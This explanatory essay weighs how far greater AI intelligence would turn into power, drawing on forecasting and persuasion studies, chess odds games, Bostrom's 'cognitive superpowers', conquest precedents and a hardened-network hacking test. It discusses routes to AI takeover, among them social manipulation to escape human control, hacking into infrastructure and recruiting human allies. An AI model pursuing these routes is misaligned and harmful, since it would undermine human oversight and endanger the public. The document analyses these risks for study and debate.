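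Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be most useful for work that people can evaluate when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They propose a contest between a firm run by an AI chief executive and a firm run by a human who uses AI engineers and advisers, and who can ask how each recommendation would improve something measurable, such as revenue or market share. The AI chief executive could follow a strategy too complicated to explain, like a chess engine that sacrifices its queen for reasons spread over millions of possible continuations, but its board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would do so, or that such strategies would work in an unpredictable world. They expect the AI chief executive to have at most a modest advantage.

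They also think that training a long-term planner would be hard. If an AI learns only from the final result, and every step carries a 5% risk of a dead end, only 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps, and the AI learns nothing about how to succeed from the rest. Games are easier because a program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do with decisions it made years ago.

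The contest is the right comparison, because people facing an advanced AI will have AI of their own. But the argument assumes that doing well in the long term depends on seeing far ahead. If a firm makes slightly better decisions every month and so grows 1% a month faster than its rival, its size relative to the rival will increase 3.3-fold in ten years, even if it never looks more than a month ahead. The human chief executive's AI advisers could provide the same monthly advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the human's involvement helps or hurts. Chess is a discouraging precedent. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines regularly beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once engines became so strong that the human partners were no longer useful. A business is less well defined than chess, so human judgment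 may stay useful there for longer. But if the human has to approve every decision, the firm may react more slowly than its rival.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that humans can't match, whereas their argument has to rule out all of them. This overstates what they have to show, since they claim only that such strategies are unlikely. But one success could be enough if the stakes were high.

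Evidence is mixed on how a forecaster's advantage changes with the horizon. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested how well AI models forecast quantities that change over time. Given only past values, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 beat a crude method that repeats the previous season's figures, but only at short horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol did 7.1% worse than the crude method at medium horizons and 4.9% worse at long ones. Barak and Edelman expect this pattern.

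In another comparison, the advantage grew at longer horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol and MoiraiAgent, a forecasting system that can use tools, both received extra information about influences on each series. MoiraiAgent led by 4.6% at short horizons, 14.3% at medium ones and 22.9% at long ones. This is compatible with Barak and Edelman's view if those series remain predictable that far ahead, since more skill should then help. But it shows that their conclusion depends on how far ahead events can be predicted, and nobody knows how far that is in business and politics.

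### Cognitive scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data on Swedish men, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues took from army entrance tests. The average score on these tests is 5, and the standard deviation is 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
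| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Chief executives and politicians, whose decisions Barak and Edelman consider longer-term, scored lower on these tests than doctors and lawyers. The heads of the largest firms nevertheless earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the skills these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They concede that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but find it implausible that firms paying so much would choose so badly.

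The data show that firms and voters do not choose leaders mainly for their test scores, but they don't show that cognitive ability matters little for leadership, because leaders also need other traits. Suppose a company picks the best one in a thousand men on the sum of several unrelated and equally important traits, such as reasoning, stamina, charm and tolerance for risk. The men it picks will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on each trait if there are four traits, and 0.84 if there are sixteen, which is almost exactly the figure for heads of large firms. With sixteen traits, reasoning would matter as much as any other trait, yet the leaders' scores would look unremarkable. Doctors may score higher partly because medical schools select for grades.

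Chief executives of larger firms score higher in the table. Barak and Edelman count dealing with more people as part of a longer horizon, so the scores rise with the horizon, which is the opposite of what they suggest. The pattern could also arise because larger firms can choose from more candidates. Researchers would have to compare the results of more and less able chief executives in similar firms to find out whether ability helps.

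The division of jobs by planning horizon is also doubtful because, as another reader pointed out, science can require very long plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. However jobs are divided, the table compares groups of men whose averages differ by less than one standard deviation, so it can't show what a mind far outside the human range would do as chief executive.

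### A forecast about forecasting and persuasion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a claim of this kind that is easier to test. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

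They reasoned that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", an unavoidable amount of chance, and that people are already close to the limit. They argued that machines dominate chess because speed matters so much there. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, answers that we can't tell how random the world is from our limited understanding of it. People used to predict protein structures with about 40% accuracy, and anyone could have taken that for a natural limit until AlphaFold reached about 90%.

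### AI against expert forecasters

The newest comparison comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

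The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave the outcome a 50% chance and the bots gave it 41%, the bots would score −20. The last column of the table converts each season's score into the typical ratio between the two probabilities, as if every question were yes-or-no.

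| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

Individual professionals still have a small lead over the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, but professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

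ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with them, and that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to score above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But that difference was well within what chance could produce. The institute had also last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

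Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Still, having forecasters work largely alone is a serious flaw in a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which emphasises teams. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this flaw, because the professionals answered the same questions as the bots and could discuss them.

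Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, superforecasters beat the market, while an AI system only matched it. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the AI at one point gave it less than 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that such certainty was justified.

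Few forecasters beat a market reliably. On ForecastBench's market questions, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the Cassi system and the superforecasters' median, had convincingly beaten the price they were given. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four AI models forecast all 104 matches, and none was more accurate than the betting market. These results fit the idea that good forecasters are close to a limit. But a market combines the knowledge of many people, some of whom use AI, so failing to beat it doesn't show that nobody ever could.

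The models may also make the same mistakes. In Guo's experiment, they agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Human forecasters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a team averages its forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes replacing people with AI as "a shift from idiosyncratic human error toward systematic model error". Adding bots that make the same mistakes improves a team's forecasts little, and adding bad ones makes them worse. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

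So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held, since no AI has meaningfully outperformed the best human teams. But the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year. Their scores should now level off near zero if people are close to the limit of forecasting, and keep rising if the limit is well above us. The results of spring and summer 2026 are too close together to show which is happening.

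An AI that is only as accurate as the experts can still be much faster. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A system built by Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than ours, but that thorough research can often replace judgment. Decision-makers could also ask such a system about hundreds of possible choices, which would be too slow and expensive with a team of people.

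None of these contests tests Barak and Edelman's claim about long-term strategy. The Metaculus questions are about events a few months away at most. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are also mostly short-term.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI has moved further ahead of trained people in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with either an AI or a human who tried to change their mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters whose pay depended on how persuasive they were. The AI outperformed the debaters and professional canvassers. In an experiment on charitable giving, it was nearly three times as effective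 as the canvassers.

Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, which included feedback on how persuasive they had been. They were then as persuasive as the AI, but only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from producing more text faster, rather than from arguments no human could think of. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated speed as an advantage in games like chess, but it evidently helps in text conversations too.

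A more capable model isn't automatically much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. According to a check of 466,769 of the models' claims, the same methods also made them less accurate, which is another reason not to treat ability as one quantity.

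Changing what people do is different from changing what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. People who learned more from a conversation changed their opinions more, but were not noticeably more likely to sign.

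Some of AI's advantage in persuasion may come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. This advantage could shrink if people learn to argue with AI.

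Barak and Edelman were sceptical about AI's power to manipulate people, and compared such an AI to a clever adult trying to get a toy from a child or a bone from a dog. Heninger and Johnson add that chaos in the brain might make some human behaviour impossible to predict, and therefore harder to control. But a persuader doesn't need to predict each reply. It can read the reply and adjust, as the pinball player does after every bounce, and it succeeds if enough people change their minds. Chaos might still prevent precise control over one particular person for a long time, which none of these experiments tested.

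Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about people acting against their own interest, and the closest test of it is a simulated scam. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes an experiment that imitated "pig butchering", a fraud in which the scammer befriends a victim before asking for money. Participants trusted a chatbot more than a human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked. People may be more careful with their savings than in a simulation, and donors to charity may be glad they gave, so this part of the prediction is not yet clearly refuted. But the reason behind it, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, is hard to reconcile with an AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers.

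Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warns that AI's success at persuading people in experiments may not carry over to the real world. Participants agree to the conversation, while voters and customers can ignore a message, and a rival's AI may be telling them the opposite. A chief executive has an easier audience, because employees and investors have reasons to listen. An AI chief executive might forecast the next decade no better than its human rival but still be better at getting people to follow its plan.

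## How far greater ability turns into greater power

An AI that is good at getting people to follow its plans has at least one way of turning ability into power. Davis thinks Bostrom takes such conversions for granted. He complains that in Bostrom's book a superintelligence can easily outwit eight billion people who object to being enslaved or exterminated. In the happier scenarios it nearly eliminates the danger from supervolcanoes and ends the risk of war, all "just by virtue of its superintelligence". Davis objects first to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power, which he answered with the elephant and the mouse. He also objects to a second assumption, that enough intelligence makes its owner practically omnipotent. The second could be false even if the first were true, since power could grow with intelligence for a long time and still reach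 a limit.

### Clever people and powerful people

Grace treats intelligence as one of several resources that help people gain power, along with money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. She knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh all the others. Elephants don't rule gnats, but the two hardly compete, so this is weak evidence about rivals. Her human examples are more relevant. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. The Manhattan Project was still a long effort after John von Neumann joined it. Many people who get rich through cognitive ability, such as novelists and comedians, do so by displaying it to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, get rich less often.

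Grace also notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. These figures match a 2007 study of American baby boomers by the economist Jay Zagorsky, who found a difference of about $200 to $600 per IQ point. Inflation alone would raise these two-decade-old figures by well over half. Even so, a 2007 meta-analysis by Tarmo Strenze found a modest link between intelligence and income. The correlation was about 0.2, so intelligence accounts for around 4% of the variation in income.

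In 2023, Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's entrance test. Average scores rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. This shows that extreme pay is not a sign of extreme intelligence, though, as with the Swedish chief executives, it doesn't show that extra ability is useless to a high earner.

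Companies already have abilities far beyond any individual's, and Grace notes that the usual argument for an AI takeover would apply to them almost word for word. They seek power and pursue goals that differ from ours, and they cause real problems, but they haven't taken over the world. One reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. If that is why companies stay under control, the argument about AI has to rely on the absence of such people, because an argument from superior ability alone would wrongly imply that companies would take over too.

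### Whether humans are too alike to tell

One objection is that humans differ too little for comparisons between them to show what a much larger gap would do. Grace replies that human differences are large. In chess, she estimates that the best players are about 2,000 Elo points above the worst, and that amateurs are between 400 and 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. These rough figures don't resolve the objection. Humans cover most of the range from random play to the world champion if amateurs are 400 points above the program, but less than half of it if they are 2,800 points above. Neither estimate measures how much better than the champion a player could be.

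The earnings data are also a poor guide beyond the human range. At Grace's upper figure of about $617 per IQ point, Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 would earn about $3.9 million a year more than an average person, which is less than some footballers earn. This forecast isn't credible, because the data describe people who work similar hours and can't copy themselves, while a machine might work longer hours and make copies of itself. So the modest returns to intelligence among humans are good evidence against a slightly smarter machine taking control, but weak evidence about a vastly smarter one.

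Starting resources also matter. Grace imagines two people, Charlotte and David, and asks whether Charlotte's greater intelligence would increase her share of control even if David had more of everything else. Suppose Charlotte owns 1% of their combined wealth and increases hers by 20% a year, while David increases his by 5%. Her wealth relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2/1.05, or about 1.14, each year, and she overtakes him in the thirty-fifth year. If larger fortunes grow faster, she may never catch up. For most of those 35 years, David is also rich enough to stop her if he sees what is happening.

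### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a way to think about such limits in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists define the marginal return to labour or land as the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project may likewise run out of something that intelligence can't replace. He names five such limits:

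- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can start.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Humans impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and an unwillingness to change their habits.
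- Physical laws rule some things out, including travel faster than light.

A simple formula shows how much the first limit matters. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and a machine thinks s times as fast as people do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
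|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If a drug takes ten years to develop and eight of them go on trials, infinitely fast thinking saves only two years. But the formula assumes that the machine carries out the same trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a developer who could tell in advance which would succeed would avoid most of the waiting too. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of the limits over time, and predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The formula allows this tenfold speed-up only if intelligence can save at least 90% of the time that biological research now takes.

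Skill can also have more than proportional effects. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post about AI that is only modestly better than people, describes a programmer who plans twice as many steps as a project needs and takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, and a weaker team that takes twice as long because of inefficiency at each of five layers will take 32 times as long overall. The post therefore expects superior ability to matter most in complex and novel work. But it adds that an assembly-line worker can't move faster than the line, and that AI researchers have to wait for expensive hardware. It leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research.

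### What a mind is connected to

Sotos argues that a mind needs some way to act on the world before any of these other limits matters. Patients with locked-in syndrome can think but can barely move or communicate, and a machine without any connection to the outside world would be equally powerless, however intelligent. He distinguishes the "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and words. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos writes that the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

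Sotos concludes that a superintelligence might add little to the dangers that humans already pose. Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. The median time until one of them does it is about 0.693/(3,000 × 10⁻⁶), or 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance as one biologist would shorten this by 28 days.

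This result depends on giving the machine the same chance as a biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance per year, equivalent to about 50,000 more biologists. He gives this case little weight because he thinks many dangerous biologists are more likely and will come sooner. Yet by his formula, this one machine would cut the median from 231 years to 13. We can't use the calculation to determine whether intelligence makes an agent much more dangerous, because it assumes how dangerous the machine is.

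### Chess with a piece missing

Chess games at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, can measure how much skill compensates for a lack of resources. *Intermediate Superintelligence* maintained that a computer could not beat the human champion if it started without its queen. That is no longer certain in very fast games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, only drew a queen-odds match against the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, with about a minute per side in each game. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura also lost longer matches to Leela at knight odds and rook odds.

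The table gives results against opponents with known ratings. Most come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Opponent | Approximate rating | Leela starts without | Human's starting time | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | 2670 | Knight | Minutes | 2, 2, 6 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 2670 | Knight | Minutes | 6, 7, 1 |
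| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 2470 | Knight | 60 minutes | 1, 5, 2 |
| Nakamura | 2800 | Rook | 3 minutes | 7, 5, 2 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | 2714 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes | 39, 11, 9 |
| Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 2166 | Rook | 90 minutes | 18, 8, 5 |

In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points from 31 games, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 155 points above the opposition is expected to score that much, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. It did better against titled players, partly because it often let weaker ones draw early by repeating moves. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a human rated about 2400 would be evenly matched with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. With so few games, either estimate could easily be off by 100 points.

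How large a lead does a piece offset, then? If Leela's rating without a handicap is 3600, a knight makes up for a lead of 1,000 points and a rook for 1,200. Without the handicap, the formula would give Leela 99.7% of the points against a player rated 2600, and the missing knight reduces that to 50%. Leela Chess Zero values a knight at about three pawns and a rook at about four, so each pawn offsets roughly 300 points. (It based these values partly on the same games, so they are not independent evidence.)

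The 3600 figure is uncertain. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026) rates a version of Leela at 4080 in games between engines that start with shuffled back rows, which would raise the two leads to 1,480 and 1,680. The same list rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093, while another list in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)* rates it at 3827. Leela was also below full strength in Jerusalem, because it played at high speed on home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once.

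If a human rated 2600 is an even match for an engine that starts without a knight, a human at Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 should score about 84% against it, whatever the engine's own rating. In a slow game, a one-knight advantage is therefore enough to turn the best human's almost certain defeat by a machine into a comfortable win.

The humans need time to use their extra material. In fast games at rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and titled players had three minutes plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that, after more than 400 games by various players, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had come out ahead, by 20 to 14. Many players got into closed positions where they couldn't see how to win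 without giving material back.

### Using an opponent's mistakes

A player who starts a rook down should lose to perfect play, so Leela depends on its opponent's mistakes. It keeps the position complicated until the human overlooks something. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it at rook odds played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, while some people lost with 90–92%. The winners simplified into endgames where their extra material was decisive.

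More calculation can even make a chess program worse at winning from a handicap. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested the program Leela, starting without its queen, against a fixed opponent. With its usual search method, Leela won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. Searching deeper made it play more as if its opponent were perfect. Joshi changed the search so that, after a limited number of positions, Leela stopped refining its model of the opponent's replies and kept predicting some bad ones, while still searching its own moves deeply. Its success rate at 20,000 positions rose to 82%.

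Training for the handicap mattered too. Leela lost 7–3 to Navara, then nine months later beat Liang, who had nearly the same rating, 9½–4½. That is an improvement of about 280 Elo points, although the matches were short. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the gain to a neural network trained specifically for odds games. Overcoming a shortage of resources is therefore partly a separate skill that ordinary ratings don't measure.

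Several of these findings should carry over to less closed settings. A large advantage in ability can make up for a substantial shortage of resources, but not for every shortage, since a player with only a king can't give checkmate however well they play. Extra time and a simple situation both help the less able side. A machine that wanted to overcome people with more resources would therefore probably do better in a fast, confusing conflict than in a slow one with clear rules.

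The number of rating points that makes up for a missing piece in chess doesn't apply outside chess. Chess players can't acquire extra pieces before the game or recruit their opponent's. Elsewhere, a clever agent may be able to borrow or steal resources and persuade its opponents' allies to switch sides, which would make ability worth more than it is in chess. But its opponents can also form alliances or refuse to engage. And a newly built AI with no property would be at a much larger disadvantage against the whole of humanity than a chess player who starts without a knight.

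### Six superpowers

So far, the more capable side has had a general lead but fewer resources. A narrower lead could be enough for dominance if it came in the right place. Yampolskiy writes that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. Bostrom's book names six candidates, which it calls "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists them along with their uses:

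| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest |

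Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so hacking better than any human expert isn't enough. But an AI need not begin with all six superpowers. Strong skill at AI research might let it build the social skills it lacks, and Chalmers suggested that one capacity could lead to others in this way. An AI with money could also hire people for many of the abilities it lacks.

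Whether a lead is decisive depends on how others respond. In the discussion below the summary, one commenter worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it so well that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets and make people sign for their shares in person before tolerating that. Skill at trading brings power only while others accept the results of the trades. Hacking and technology for weapons or surveillance depend less on such consent.

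### Conquest without greater intelligence

Small groups have overcome far larger societies without being more intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued from such cases that modest advantages in technology and strategy can let a small force take over a much larger one within a few years.

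The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and experience of earlier conquests. They also benefited from circumstances that had little to do with their abilities. Sotos attributes the fall of Aztec civilization to smallpox, which killed the emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule fought beside Cortés. The Incas had just been through a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Cortés's 500 men therefore did not defeat an empire alone, although he did have the skill to recruit and lead his allies.

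These conquests are also famous because they succeeded. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar equipment, and only four survived. The last independent Inca state held out until 1572. The cases show that conquest doesn't require general superiority, but they don't show that better weapons usually lead to conquest.

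For a machine, the alliances may be the most important part of the precedent. An AI that offered one country or faction an advantage over its rivals could gain soldiers, factories and legal protection without building or stealing them. It would need to be persuasive and understand local politics, but it would not need to be able to defeat everyone at once.

### A hardened network

Hacking is the superpower with the clearest recent measurement. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network. They succeeded without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security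 research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

The conditions favoured the attackers. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company might notice the intrusion and disconnect its machines. The test therefore does not show that either model could defeat a competent security team, let alone the world's combined defences, as Bostrom's definition requires.

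Even so, this is strong evidence that a model can gain a dangerous lead before it is better in general. When Epoch tried to automate its research, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed runs for a discovery. It would do an employee's job there poorly, but it can get into a hardened network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts, more than any human team could make for that price.

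Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. Grace argues that an independent AI should always be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, and that such people may do as well as the AI on large, slow tasks. She expects the independent AI to keep its advantage where events move quickly, because consulting a tool takes time. Responding during an attack is a fast task, but repairing a network beforehand is slow enough that the extra time may help defenders, as the extra minutes helped Leela's opponents.

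Successful hacking would also weaken one of Davis's proposals for controlling advanced AI. He suggested having conventional, well-understood programs run the power grid and nuclear weapons, so that no AI would have such physical power. But an AI that can break into those programs doesn't need to be put in charge of them. The proposal protects people only if the AI can't get into the systems, and Sotos notes that much of the equipment that supplies food, water and energy is connected to the internet.

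## What the less capable party can still do for the more capable one

An AI that had broken into a power grid would still need someone to repair the lines, at least until robots could do it, so it might do better to trade with people than to fight them. Skeptics often reply, "We don't trade with ants." They assume that we can do whatever ants can do, only better, and that we would simply take anything of theirs we wanted. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that both assumptions are mostly false, and that the real reason we don't trade with ants would not apply to AI's dealings with people.

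### A cafeteria swept by ants

Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, check inside walls for smoke or rot, and guard crops against other insects, as they have done for farmers since about the year 400. They could also agree to stay out of our kitchens. We can't get much of this by force, because killing ants would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

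Grace estimates the cost of one such job, sweeping the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants might want more than bare subsistence. She bases their work rate on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so a colony could sweep it for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

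These are rough guesses, and the colony that strips the carcass may not have a million members. But even at five times the price, the ants would cost less than one hour of human cleaning. Floors are also among the least promising jobs for ants, since a pipe is much harder than a floor for us to clean but probably not much harder for an ant. So humans are not better than ants at everything, even though the comparison is the favourite illustration of general superiority, just as we are not better than every animal at every laboratory task.

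In Grace's view, what prevents such deals is that people and ants can't communicate. Nobody can explain to a colony which jobs need doing or offer it payment, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even a little communication would be enough to start trading. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house immediately, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to us, so they don't face this obstacle in trading with us.

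A superintelligence might have ideas we could never follow, but Grace doubts that trade requires us to follow them. Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and learn to tell them where food and predators are, but can't explain infectious disease to them. Such humans could hire ants to fetch something, but not to help run a quarantine.

Grace concedes that machines may eventually do everything we can, which would make us less useful to them than ants could be to us, since ants can do many things we can't. But she points out that machines might become very powerful before then, in which case people could keep a range of niche jobs for a while.

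### Animals that understand us

Gwern Branwen replied to Grace that we own animals rather than trade with them, even though we can communicate with many of them and some even understand payment. A film dog like Lassie gets a biscuit even if she earns her trainer millions, and if a dog won't cooperate, breeders can produce one that will. Beekeepers take the honey, replace it with cheap syrup and destroy troublesome hives. Gwern added that nothing a chimpanzee can do would justify the risk that it will attack someone and the cost of keeping it, which is more than $20,000 a year.

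Another reader answered with a counterexample. They would happily give a dog extra treats to stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but they can't explain the offer to the dog. Better communication would evidently make some deals possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the stronger side will offer one. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and wanted their skills, but took their work by force.

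Ants may lack more than communication. To sweep a cafeteria, they would have to recognise when the floor was clean enough and find the bin after someone had moved it. That would take a much better mind as well as a language. The saying is therefore partly right, since limited ability is one reason ants make poor employees.

A further reply lists four conditions for trade with ant colonies. We would have to be able to communicate with them easily, they would have to keep their bargains and do useful tasks reliably, and no technology could do those tasks with fewer resources. Humans can meet the first three, but the commenter expects us to fail the fourth because a superintelligence could build something that does any human job with fewer resources. This is a plausible claim about where technology ends up, but it leaves open when that happens, and Grace's argument concerns the time before then.

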